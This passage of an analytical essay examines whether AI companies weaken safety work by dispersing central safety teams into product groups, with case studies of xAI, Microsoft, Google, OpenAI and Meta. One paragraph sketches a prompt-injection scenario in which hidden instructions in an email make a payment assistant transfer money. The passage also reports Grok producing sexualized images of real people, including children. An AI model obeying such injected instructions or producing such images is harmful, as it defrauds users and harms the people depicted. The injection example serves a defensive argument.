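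Growth also increases the need for someone to carry lessons between groups. Rakova and colleagues' interviewees hoped that a solution found in one department would spread quickly to the rest through established channels. The same paper cites Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who studied how companies protect privacy. They recommended building expertise inside business units, but also having a privacy professional lead the work across the company and putting privacy on the board's agenda. This approach is close to a hub-and-spoke model, and it addresses the problem of growth while keeping central leadership.

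This claim is the easiest of the four to check. A company needs to count its safety staff, its products and the releases that a specialist examined, and see whether staff and examined releases keep pace with products. The harms that specialists prevented would be harder to count. Metcalf and colleagues note that companies rarely talk about products they chose not to launch, so some of the best work of both central and embedded staff probably never becomes public.

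### Elon Musk's version

In February 2026, Elon Musk took the claim about shared responsibility to its extreme. His company xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, had just lost several senior people. Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) reports that they included Jimmy Ba, a cofounder who had led both research and safety. Musk said that some of the departures were part of a reorganization to "improve speed of execution", as quoted in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

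Two former employees gave The Verge, a technology news site, a different explanation, Tangermann reports in *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company's Carelessness*. One called safety "a dead org at xAI" and said the company had let its safety team go, leaving little more than basic filters against the worst material, such as sexual images of children. The other said that there was "zero safety whatsoever" in the company and that Musk associated safety with censorship. This person also said that engineers put new work straight into the product and that for a long time no human reviewed it.

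Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, posted some of these remarks online, and he reproduces Musk's reply in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. Musk wrote that "everyone's job is safety" and that this was better than "some fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders". He did not claim that xAI had a safety team. He said that Tesla and SpaceX had no safety teams, yet Tesla made the safest car and SpaceX had the safest rocket, and that NASA trusted SpaceX's Dragon capsule to carry astronauts.

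Musk has a point about fake departments. A team that can only publish principles and give advice may reassure the public more than it protects them, and Meta's Responsible AI team at times came close to being such a team. But a company can also respond to this problem by giving its safety team some power.

Musk's comparison with Tesla and SpaceX is weaker. Mowshowitz replied that Tesla has a team for environment, health and safety, and that SpaceX has a flight safety team and a mission assurance team. The Tesla example doesn't settle much, because such teams usually protect workers and the area around a factory, and Musk was talking about the safety of the cars. The SpaceX teams are directly relevant. If Mowshowitz is right about them, Musk's best example is a company that expects every engineer to care about safety and also has staff who work only on safety. NASA also decides for itself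 whether a spacecraft is fit to carry its astronauts, and there is no obvious equivalent for a new version of Grok.

Mowshowitz agrees that safety should be everyone's job, but points out that the same is true of security, recruiting and controlling costs, and that companies still need dedicated teams for these things. Most supporters of embedding would presumably agree, since they want to put specialists beside the builders, whereas Musk defended having no safety department at all. Trouble at xAI is therefore only weak evidence against embedding as other companies practice it. It is better evidence of what happens when a company relies on the builders' sense of responsibility alone.

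The former employees were anonymous, and some may have had grievances. But their account fits what happened with Grok, which had generated sexualized images of real people, including children. These images had spread widely on X, Musk's social network. If everyone at the company had taken responsibility for safety, many people could have objected before that happened.

At least one engineer says he did object. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Devin Kim sued xAI in a California state court in June 2026. He alleges that he repeatedly told his supervisors the company was neglecting safety while developing Grok, and that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present to its leaders on the subject. xAI may have had other reasons for dismissing him. If a court finds that he is right, xAI fired an engineer for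 attending to safety, which Musk later described as everyone's job.

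## The argument that embedding takes away authority and focus

Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI describes an employee taking a safety concern to supervisors who are responsible for the product. Critics of embedding expect this to become the normal route for concerns once specialists work under product managers, and they think embedding weakens safety work in three ways. Specialists lose authority because they must raise objections with a manager whom the company rewards for shipping. They lose focus because urgent product work displaces safety work. They also lose the advantages of scale because a few people in each group can't run a large test or see a risk that crosses products.

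Central teams have some of the same problems, so the argument depends on showing that embedding makes them worse. Most of the evidence comes from interviews with people who did the work. The studies did not follow the same staff before and after a move, which would have been a much better test.

### Authority

Ruth, the reviewer from the earlier example, can gradually lose authority once she reports to the head of the chatbot group. He has a launch date to meet, while the harm from a fault may come much later, to people he will never meet, and perhaps nobody will connect it with his decision. He could honestly conclude that the fault is minor, and he also decides whether anyone above him hears about it. Ruth notices which of her reports he welcomes, and after a few releases she may stop bringing him the doubtful cases. He then no longer has to overrule her, and an outsider reading the group's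 records would find no disagreement.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes several parts of this process, based on interviews with 25 people. Most worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, while four worked in machine learning without that focus. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. The study is therefore better evidence of what obstructs safety work than of how often this happens.

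Product launches were one of the main obstacles. A former engineer, whom the researchers call Morgan, said sometimes no vice president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of someone's launch. Another interviewee said product teams were friendly to her suggestions but then told her they had no time before the launch. Product managers usually controlled the time and money needed for repairs, such as relabeling a faulty dataset. A man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to be the one telling teams to cancel launches, with nothing to protect him if they objected.

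These complaints apply to central teams as well. Many of the interviewees had ethics jobs, some on dedicated teams, and still lacked a powerful sponsor. But the head of a central team can at least argue with a product head in front of an executive. Even if she loses, the executive has heard her objection. An embedded specialist who reports to the product head may never get to raise an objection with an executive. Critics find the same conflict of interest in some well-known failures in aviation and banking.

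For *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers in the summer of 2022 about ethical concerns with software they had been asked to work on, and interviewed 21 of them. They recruited participants through Twitter, programming forums and a developer meetup. The respondents had written code for 17 years on average. They were not safety specialists, and only one interviewee worked for a very large technology company at the time. But like embedded staff, they knew the product and answered to the people who were building or selling it.

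Some of these engineers knew how to fix the problem but couldn't get it fixed. One engineer's boss wanted an app to track employees' locations all the time, often on their personal phones. The engineer suggested turning the tracking off whenever an employee left the work site. His boss agreed about privacy but rejected the solution as too much work. Another engineer realized that rounding map coordinates would wrongly deny some property owners flood insurance, and proposed that the software flag doubtful cases near a boundary for a further check. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit.

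The same engineer had more success when he reported a problem with safety simulations for construction cranes. After several prominent crane accidents, everyone was nervous about errors, and the organization investigated and found a mistake in the data. He was presumably just as skilled and persuasive in the insurance case, but in the crane case the people in charge already wanted to find such faults. Embedding may therefore work well for faults that a product group wants to fix, but do much less about those it would rather keep.

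Managers and clients usually decided whether anyone would fix a problem, so the engineers' main power was to refuse or leave. This was easier for people with savings, no dependents or enough seniority to move to another project. Workers on employer-sponsored visas had much less freedom, since losing a job could force them to leave the country. One engineer got management to reconsider a rushed update to hospital software by telling his manager to write him up or fire him. Launch authority would let a specialist get a release reconsidered without risking her job.

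Trusting their manager made it easier for some respondents to speak up, but others found a likeable boss harder to confront. One said that working remotely had helped him because he cared less about what his manager thought. Embedded specialists may also find it harder to confront managers they like.

Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had concerns, so they cannot estimate how common such concerns are. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on a survey of 421 developers, more than half of whom had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. That suggests concerns are common, but it does not show how often managers prevented developers from acting on them.

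Supporters of embedding can reply that a central team's formal power over launches may not exist in practice. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight companies. One scientist's company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, but before a major launch the scientist's team learned that it had three months and that "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Many interviewees thought their job was to supply good information. Several seemed content to leave the decision to product managers, and people with that attitude will rarely use a veto even if they have one.

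Still, Ahlawat and colleagues found that formal release procedures gave ethics staff more power in negotiations. Product teams that expected a review also had to think about possible harms in advance. An unused veto may therefore mean that reviewers are afraid to use it, or that product teams fix serious problems before the review. To tell which, one would need to know what changes reviewers asked for and how many they got.

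### Focus

Urgent work usually displaces safety work one request at a time. A colleague asks a safety specialist to check a new feature by Thursday, and then someone else asks her to write a warning. Both requests are reasonable and, unlike her long-term study, have deadlines. At the end of the quarter, her manager can list the features she helped release, but she has made no progress on the study.

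Ahlawat and colleagues found that product teams typically set goals for periods of two weeks to three months, while ethics teams wanted to plan much further ahead. Ethics work was likely to be put off repeatedly if it took a long time or wasn't among the product team's formal goals. Jan Leike, who had helped lead long-term safety research at OpenAI, made a related complaint about the company's priorities when he resigned in 2024.

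*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies often put responsible AI work behind other AI development. In many of them, practitioners had to fit their work into schedules and budgets set by model developers or product teams, and some had time only for a superficial check for bias. But the review does not compare central with embedded staff, and most of the studies concern older kinds of AI. The reviewers call for research on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose safety work may face different pressures.

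Deng and colleagues also conclude that responsible AI work lasts longer when companies build it into product reviews, model evaluations and launch approvals than when it is an optional extra. This supports embedding the work more than it supports putting the staff under product managers, since a company can require a safety review before every launch and have someone else manage the reviewers.

Performance measures make it harder to protect long-term work. Ali and colleagues' interviewees said that companies steered by a few "North Star" metrics, such as revenue or monthly users, and that product teams worried about any change that might lower them. A doctoral student, called James in the study, interned at a large company that depended on keeping users engaged. His job was to find evidence that the platform's harms would cost the company more than slowing things down would. He never saw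 evidence that strong while he was there, partly because the company's data systems weren't designed to produce it. Meanwhile, the company kept favoring engagement.

Embedding exposes specialists to these measures more directly. A central team can set other goals for itself, but it can't ignore these measures either. Several ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed were trying to define a metric for fairness because their companies rewarded work through metrics.

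Central teams also get distracted. Ahlawat and colleagues found ethics staff putting off reusable tools to deal with elections, bad press and other urgent problems. The staff also spent a lot of time getting to know product teams, which didn't have to share their plans. One interviewee's team had engineers, designers and product managers but no product, so it had to find products to work on. An embedded specialist can skip much of that, and a fair comparison should count the time she saves.

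Ali and colleagues' interviewees also struggled with frequent reorganizations. James had three bosses during a three-month internship and couldn't find out what his predecessors had already tried. Ethics staff depended on personal relationships to get anything done, and a reorganization could suddenly break these up. Frances Haugen described a similar loss after Facebook dissolved Civic Integrity. This is an argument against moving safety staff often, including from product teams back into a central team. But product groups also merge and close, and an embedded specialist whose group disappears may have no central team to return to.

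### Scale

Some safety work needs several people at the same time. To test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a company might need a biologist, an engineer to build the test, and others to run it and judge the answers. A product group with two or three specialists doesn't have enough people. The group's head also has little reason to lend those specialists out for a test that mostly benefits other groups.

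Other risks appear only when someone looks at two products together. Suppose one group builds an assistant that reads a user's email and another builds one that makes payments. Each works safely alone, but if the company connects them, a criminal might send an email with hidden instructions that cause the second assistant to transfer money. The specialist in each group could test her own product thoroughly and still miss the problem.

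Shared tools are also easier to maintain centrally. A product manager told Ahlawat and colleagues that having the ethics team run one measurement service for many product teams saved those teams from repeating the work and gave the company consistent results. Other ethics staff built filters for harmful content that every group could use. Without such tools, groups' practices may diverge. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025), based on an assessment of several semi-independent business units, reports that local teams interpreted the same principles differently depending on their field, region and stage of development. Some of this variation is sensible, since a medical product needs different rules from a shopping site, but it makes risks harder to compare.

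A central team can use its wider view only if product groups talk to it. Ali and colleagues interviewed Siva, a director at a large technology company who had never consulted its fairness team. He said that a small team could not keep auditing all the company's products, and that ethical problems rarely arose because the company was well managed. Academics had criticized the company and his part of it several times for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at large companies whether they had heard of a responsible AI team there. Of the six who answered, only one had. The sample is tiny, but it's a bad sign that five people with so much influence over products didn't know whom to ask.

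There is also evidence for the supporters' claim that a separate safety department makes others careless. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of how product managers make ethical decisions about generative AI, found that some did nothing about responsible AI because they believed other teams were handling it. These managers usually worked at larger, more specialized organizations. One said he trusted that his colleagues had already approved the tool he was using.

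### An illustration with 24 specialists

A hypothetical example can show how these effects combine. Suppose a company moves 24 safety specialists from a central team into eight product groups, three in each. They spend a share *s* of their time on safety and the rest on ordinary product work. Each hour they spend on safety is worth *m* hours of the central team's work, because embedded staff know the product better and can give advice sooner.

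If the specialists spent all their time on safety before the move, the central team did 24 people's worth of safety work. After the move, they do 24 × *s* × *m* people's worth, so the move helps only if *s* × *m* is greater than 1.

| Share of time kept for safety (*s*) | Full-time equivalents per group | Value an embedded hour must exceed (*m*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 1.33 |
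| 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 4.00 |

If the specialists keep half their time for safety, each embedded hour has to be worth more than two central hours. That is a high but plausible requirement. If half of the central team's advice came too late to use and all the embedded advice came in time, *m* would already be 2, and any benefit from knowing the product better would make the move worthwhile. The required *m* is also lower if the central team was wasting time. If its members spent a fifth of their hours looking for product teams to work with, *s* × *m* would only have to exceed 0.8, so *m* would have to exceed 1.6. But if the specialists keep only a quarter of their time for safety, even very well-informed ones would struggle to make up the loss.

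The calculation assumes that hours in different groups can be added together, which isn't true for every task. A test might need four full-time people at once. The central team could staff it and have 20 people left. After the move, no single group could staff it, even if its three specialists did nothing but safety work. If they had only half their time for safety work, three groups would have to lend all of that time, and someone would have to persuade three product heads to agree.

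Suppose a concern must pass through three managers to reach the top of the company, and each passes it on with probability 0.7. It has about a 34% chance of getting there (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If executives can recognize a risk only by comparing reports from two groups, and the two chains of managers act independently, the chance that both reports arrive is about 12%. These figures could be too low, because a concern that convinces one manager may be more likely to convince the next, or too high, because managers may soften a concern as they pass it on.

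A central team may have fewer managers between a specialist and the top. If the head of safety is the only one, and also passes on 70% of concerns, a concern has a 70% chance of reaching the top. The company could do slightly better while keeping all three product managers if each passed on 90% of concerns, because about 73% would then reach the top. To get managers to do that, it would probably have to stop penalizing them for the delays these concerns cause.

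## Whether the people and the work survived the move

Whether embedding works depends heavily on how much of their time specialists still spend on safety. Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI do not seem to have published that figure for the staff they moved. They have mostly said that the work will continue elsewhere in the company. That can prove wrong if specialists leave or are given other work. It can also prove wrong less visibly, when everyone still works on safety but nobody is responsible any longer for a job the whole team used to share, such as reviewing every new project.

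Reporters have covered the end of five teams at Microsoft, Google and OpenAI in enough detail to partly check whether the people and the work survived. Only Microsoft said that the work would move into product teams. Google merged most of its team into a larger central group, and OpenAI spread its people across research and other teams. The cases are therefore better evidence about breaking up safety teams than about moving them into product teams.

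### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

The Ethics and Society team helped Microsoft's product designers apply the principles that the Office of Responsible AI wrote. The team was largest in 2020, when it had about 30 employees, including engineers, designers and philosophers, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. It devised a role-playing game in which designers imagined how a product might hurt people. A former employee said colleagues would read the company's principles and not know how they applied, so the team showed them and wrote rules where there were none.

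In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, explained the decision at a staff meeting, and Platformer obtained a recording. He said that the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, were pressing for OpenAI's newest models to reach customers "at a very high speed". Because of this pressure, he said, much of the team would move elsewhere. One employee asked him to reconsider, and he refused. When staff asked about the team's future, he said it was not going away but "evolving toward putting more of the energy within the individual product teams".

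Both reasons may have been sincere. An executive in a hurry could well want advisers beside the engineers, because early advice delays a launch less than late advice. But a company that moves its specialists to go faster will probably have little patience when they ask for more time. The recording is unusually good evidence of Microsoft's motives, since Montgomery was talking to his own staff and not to the press.

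Most of the team transferred to other parts of Microsoft. Those who remained said they were now too few to carry out their plans. On 6 March 2023, they learned on a video call with Montgomery that Microsoft was eliminating the team after all, as part of layoffs that affected 10,000 employees. The people who had moved in October may have been luckier than those who stayed, because a specialist can be more secure in a product group that needs her than in a small central team that an executive can easily close.

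Microsoft replied that the Office of Responsible AI was still active and that its overall investment in the work was increasing. It said that over six years it had added people in product teams and in that office who were accountable for putting its principles into practice. Fortune (2023) took this to mean that product teams were "now stocked up with" such people, which is more than Microsoft claimed. Their number could have risen over six years and still fallen in the last six months. Microsoft also described these people as accountable "along with all of us at Microsoft", so it may be counting many whose main job is something else, like the responsible AI champions.

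Platformer counted three groups at Microsoft that dealt with AI risks even after the closure, so the company had not abandoned the subject. But no one clearly owned the narrower task of turning general principles into decisions about a particular product. Specialists embedded in product teams ought to be good at that. However, Platformer reports only that most of the team went elsewhere in Microsoft, so it isn't certain that they joined product teams, let alone that they continued this work there.

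The team's influence had been limited in any case. In 2022 its researchers warned in a memo about Bing Image Creator, a tool that makes pictures from written descriptions. Given only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, the tool produced images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own. The researchers suggested blocking the names of living artists and building a marketplace that would offer an artist's real work to anyone who searched for the name. Employees say Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in a handful of countries that October. Microsoft says it modified the tool before the launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts can be true if Microsoft made other changes. Either way, the team could recommend changes but apparently not insist on them, so its members, like Meta's, had little formal power to lose.

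### Google's Responsible Innovation team

Google's Responsible Innovation team checked internal projects against the company's AI Principles. Jen Gennai, who had helped write the principles, founded the team in 2018. Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation* describes the team as a mix of experts in ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice who worked with product and engineering teams to check whether products met Google's commitments on matters such as fairness, privacy and safety.

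In early 2024 Wired reported that Google was splitting the team. According to the technology news site BTW Media, 10% of the staff stayed and 90% moved to Trust and Safety, which fights abuse of Google's services. No layoffs were known at the time. Google's spokesman, Brian Gabriel, said the move was meant to strengthen and expand responsible AI work across the company by bringing it into an established Trust and Safety program. He would not say how Google would manage the team's work afterward.

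Project reviews were the task most at risk. BTW Media reports that the team of about 30 had completed more than 500 of them in the previous year. If the three or so people who stayed had inherited all the reviews, each would have faced about 170 a year, compared with roughly 17 per person before. So the reviews must have moved with the other 27, gone to someone else, become much quicker or become rarer. Hundreds of other Google employees worked on AI oversight, and some of them could have taken over reviews, but this team had been the most prominent and its remit covered all of Google's core services.

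The difference between the old work and the new department's work also matters. Suppose a product group wants to build a tool that guesses people's emotions from their faces. A reviewer who applies the AI Principles might ask whether Google should build it. A specialist in abuse would more naturally ask how criminals or stalkers might misuse it. One person can ask both questions, but a department organized around abuse will tend to hire and promote people who are good at the second. In April of that year, Pichai told employees that Google was investing more in AI testing within Trust and Safety, which suggests that testing was growing there. He did not mention what had happened to the project reviews.

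Most of the staff moved from one central group to a bigger one, Trust and Safety, which brought them no closer to product managers. Their old team had belonged to a compliance office in Google's global affairs division, and Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* places Trust and Safety in the same division. If their reviews suffered, pressure from a product head with a launch date would be an unlikely cause. New managers with other priorities would be a more likely one.

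Two senior members had left the team that month, before the split became public. Gennai, its leader, left suddenly, as did Sara Tangdall, its lead specialist on the ethics of the AI Principles, who took a responsible AI job at the software company Salesforce. Neither explained her departure to reporters. Since Gennai left before the split, she may have left for unrelated reasons, and Google may have split the team partly because it had lost its leader.

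### Superalignment at OpenAI

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which was to find ways of controlling a future AI more capable than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024. According to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, OpenAI then told the remaining 25 or so employees that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. The company said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024).

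As at Google, the leaders left before their team was dissolved, so the dissolution cannot have caused those two departures. Leike publicly explained that he left because "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and because his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and agreed that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. According to Kahn, the approach they then described put much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future models safe.

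There is a good case for that choice, because researchers can experiment on a model that exists and its faults can hurt people now. But it meant OpenAI wanted something different from its safety staff, which fits poorly with the idea that Superalignment's research would continue in other teams. Staff also had little time for testing. Fortune (2024), citing people familiar with the matter, reported in October that they had been allowed only nine days to test GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched the same month it dissolved the team.

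OpenAI created a new Safety and Security Committee within weeks. In May, Fortune (2024) reported that Altman would lead it and that it would make recommendations on critical decisions across all the company's projects. The committee might improve decisions about launches, but it was no replacement for two dozen researchers running experiments, and it could hardly be independent of the chief executive who led it.

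### The promised 20% of computing power

When OpenAI announced Superalignment, it promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, spread over four years. The team needed computing power to train and run the AI models on which it tested its methods. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that its quarterly budgets never came close to that share, and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team still published research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

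The size of the shortfall became clearer in April 2026, when the New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its real share at 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, and one researcher said most of this came from the oldest machines with the worst chips. Members of the team believed OpenAI was saving better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

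A share of 1% or 2% does not by itself prove that OpenAI broke its promise. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had ever explained how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 5% in each of the four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first and nearly all the rest in the last year. Under the second schedule, OpenAI was still on track when it dissolved the team. But the New Yorker reported that when Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she told him to drop the subject because the commitment had never been realistic. If that is accurate, OpenAI was not planning to make up the difference later.

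In the summer of 2024, a group of US senators asked OpenAI, in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, what steps it was taking to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research and, if it was not doing so, what the actual percentage was. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered that the company would continue to uphold its promise of 20% for "safety-related research over multiple years", as BNN Bloomberg (2024) put it. OpenAI added that it had always meant the promise to cover safety efforts across the company rather than one team.

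This broader version is much harder to check, because OpenAI could count the computing power it uses to filter harmful requests in ChatGPT, which it would need anyway to sell the product. That work is valuable, but it isn't research on controlling an AI that doesn't exist yet. A central team with a fixed budget at least has someone who notices when the budget doesn't arrive. After May 2024 the researchers had different managers, and outsiders could not tell who, if anyone, was entitled to ask for the rest.

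The team had been weak for some time before OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman regained his post. Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only team member with enough standing in the company to win more computing power. Most of them thought the shortages had worsened after the dispute, though one said the team had faced them from the beginning. Like Meta's Responsible AI team, the group had already lost its main protector when the company broke it up, so comparing the months before and after May 2024 would understate the total loss.

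### How many of OpenAI's researchers stayed

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, gave the best-known count of departures. He said that August that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work, and that only about 16 remained. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) names eight who had left in addition to Sutskever and Leike, including John Schulman, another cofounder. Kokotajlo did not think they had acted together, but that people were "sort of individually giving up".

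Kokotajlo's figures mean that nearly half of the group left within months. The figures are inexact because he had left OpenAI himself, so he relied partly on what others told him, and he had to decide who counted as working on AGI safety. The 30 came from several teams, so the figure is not a departure rate for Superalignment. There is also no comparison with other researchers at OpenAI, who may also have been leaving in large numbers for better offers. Still, the names make part of the count easy to verify, and OpenAI's reply, as Goldman quotes it, does not include a competing number. A spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and welcomed rigorous debate about risk.

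Kokotajlo also provided the best evidence for OpenAI's side. He told Goldman that some of the researchers who remained had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. This is probably true, because he was a severe critic of the company and had no reason to flatter it. Those researchers' work continued as promised, at least during the first three months.

Later evidence is thinner and less encouraging. According to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker's investigation, the magazine asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction or a similar disaster. An OpenAI representative seemed confused and replied, "That's not, like, a thing." One press officer's reaction is weak evidence, and OpenAI may have had people doing such work under another name. But the magazine would presumably have got an easier answer in 2023, when the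 work had a publicly announced team with two leaders.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI dissolved two smaller teams after Superalignment. AGI Readiness, led by Miles Brundage, advised the company on whether it and the rest of the world were prepared for AGI. In October 2024, Brundage announced that he was leaving and OpenAI was disbanding the team. Its staff were being "distributed among other teams", Fortune reports, and its economic research group was also moving. The economists at least kept a recognizable subject. It is less clear who would warn OpenAI's leaders if the company was not ready for something it was about to build. An adviser inside another team can give that warning about her own team's work, but she would need to be asked to give it about the whole company.

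A month earlier, Altman had set up a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. By February 2026 OpenAI had disbanded this team too. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that its seven employees transferred to other teams. Achiam became "chief futurist". According to the newsletter Data Phoenix, OpenAI called the change a routine reorganization and said that the others were doing similar work in new roles, but did not disclose those roles.

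OpenAI had dissolved three such teams in under two years, so calling the change "routine" is accurate but not very reassuring. OpenAI had a better argument when it described Mission Alignment as a support function. The team mostly explained the company's mission and the effects of AI to employees and the public, so dissolving it probably removed little testing or research. Data Phoenix adds that the team was also meant to keep OpenAI's internal operations consistent with the mission. That task is closer to oversight, and it is easier to neglect when spread across several departments, because each can assume that someone else is watching the company's overall direction.

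Achiam is the only member whose new role is public, and his work did change. He wrote that he would study how the world will change in response to AI, which is a research subject rather than a check on what OpenAI does. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that he had left by August 2026, about six months after the team ended, and that OpenAI also lost its heads of ethics and safety systems that summer. It is unknown whether he left because of the reorganization, but his departure shows that a new title can do little to keep work going when it depends on one person.

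### What outsiders have checked since

There seems to be no public count of how many reassigned members of any of these five teams were still at the company a year later, or of how they spent their time. Kokotajlo's estimate comes closest, but it covers a wider group and only the first few months. Reporters followed Mission Alignment's leader but not its other members. Coverage of the Microsoft, Google and AGI Readiness staff largely stopped once they had moved.

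Silence from the reassigned staff is poor evidence that things went well, because those who stay have jobs to protect. People who leave are usually freer to give interviews, but Kahn reports that in 2024, employees leaving OpenAI had to sign agreements that let the company take back their vested shares if they criticized it. Altman said that OpenAI had never used the clause and was changing the paperwork. The agreements may have kept some critics quiet but would have silenced few people with good news, so they bias the public accounts in OpenAI's favor. Reporters' preference for interviewing unhappy former employees biases the accounts the other way.

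An outsider can trace some people through professional profiles, which is how Tangdall's new job at Salesforce became known. But a profile would not show whether an "AI researcher" still studies the control of future systems or now spends her week tuning a chatbot. The companies could settle much of this without naming anyone by publishing how many of the reassigned people remained after a year, roughly what share of their time went to their former work, and which manager had taken over each of the old team's tasks.

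The evidence does not establish the harshest claim against these reorganizations, that they drive safety staff out. Four of the five team leaders named here left before or as their team ended, Microsoft laid off its last Ethics and Society staff rather than losing them to resignation, and most ordinary members initially kept a job at the same company. The companies' claim that the work continues is no better supported. Some Superalignment researchers probably did continue their work after the team ended, but in each case the company did not publicly name anyone to take over the task the team had done for everyone else.

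The table leaves out Kokotajlo's count and the estimates of Superalignment's computing power, because both depend on the word of insiders.

| Team | Size before | Company's reason | Where staff went | Known losses within a year | Task with no named successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Ethics and Society, 2022–23 | About 30 at its peak in 2020 | More effort inside product teams; speed | Most elsewhere in Microsoft | Last seven or so, laid off | Turning principles into product decisions |
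| Google Responsible Innovation, 2024 | About 30 | To expand the work through Trust and Safety | 90% to Trust and Safety; 10% stayed | Two senior members, around the time of the split | Reviewing projects against the AI Principles |
| OpenAI Superalignment, 2024 | About 25, after its leaders left | To integrate it across research | Other teams at OpenAI | Both leaders, before the break-up | Research on controlling AI smarter than people |
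| OpenAI AGI Readiness, 2024 | Unclear | Unclear | Other teams at OpenAI | Its leader | Advice on readiness for AGI |
| OpenAI Mission Alignment, 2026 | Six or seven | Routine reorganization | Other teams; leader became chief futurist | Its leader, by August 2026 | Keeping operations in line with the mission |

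## What Meta's safety staff could change after the break-up

Little is public about what the 25 or so members of Meta's Responsible AI team did after the company dispersed them in November 2023. But leaked documents, court filings and Meta's own statements show how the company made several later safety decisions. In two cases involving chatbots and children, pressure from reporters and a court led to changes. Meta acted sooner with Muse, an AI agent, holding it back for about five months to make it safer.

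| Episode | Who raised concerns | Who decided | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic AI companions, 2024 | Senior child safety staff | Zuckerberg, according to New Mexico | A judge ordered limits in August 2026; Meta said it would appeal |
| Rules for chatbots, 2025 | Reuters | Legal, public policy and engineering staff | Meta removed the passages allowing romantic talk with children |
| Automated risk reviews, 2025 | Current and former employees | Unclear; a compliance executive announced the change | Most projects no longer get a human review by default |
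| Muse agent, 2026 | Employees testing it, at least by launch week | Unnamed people at Meta | Launch moved from April to September; faults continued |

These cases are better evidence of how much power Meta gave to safety staff of any kind than of the break-up's effects. The staff who warned about AI companions worked on safety policy, lawyers helped approve the chatbot rules, and a compliance executive was in charge of the risk reviews. The break-up did not necessarily cause any of this. Responsible AI had mostly been limited to advising, and no public record shows what it would have advised in these cases.

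### Safeguards for the Llama models

Meta can cite the safety tools it released for Llama, its family of freely downloadable language models. In December 2023 it launched a collection of them for developers, called Purple Llama. One of the tools, Llama Guard, is a model that reads a user's request or a chatbot's answer and labels it safe or unsafe. A developer can run it alongside a chatbot and block anything it labels unsafe. Purple Llama also included tests of whether a model writes insecure code or helps with cyberattacks.

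Meta's generative AI group built Llama Guard, which Meta released less than three weeks after news that most of the Responsible AI staff had moved into that group. Most of the work must have happened before then, so Llama Guard is weak evidence that embedding works. It is also unclear whether any former Responsible AI staff took part. Developers who download a Llama model can choose not to use Llama Guard.

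In February 2025 Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, which covered models that might help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon. Meta said it would not release a model that reached the "high" risk level until it had reduced the risk, and would stop developing one that reached the "critical" level. Senior decision-makers would review evidence from researchers inside and outside the company. On paper, executives could stop a dangerous model that a product group wanted to ship. But the framework did not cover what chatbots might say to children, the subject of the best-documented dispute between Meta and its safety staff.

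### Warnings about AI companions

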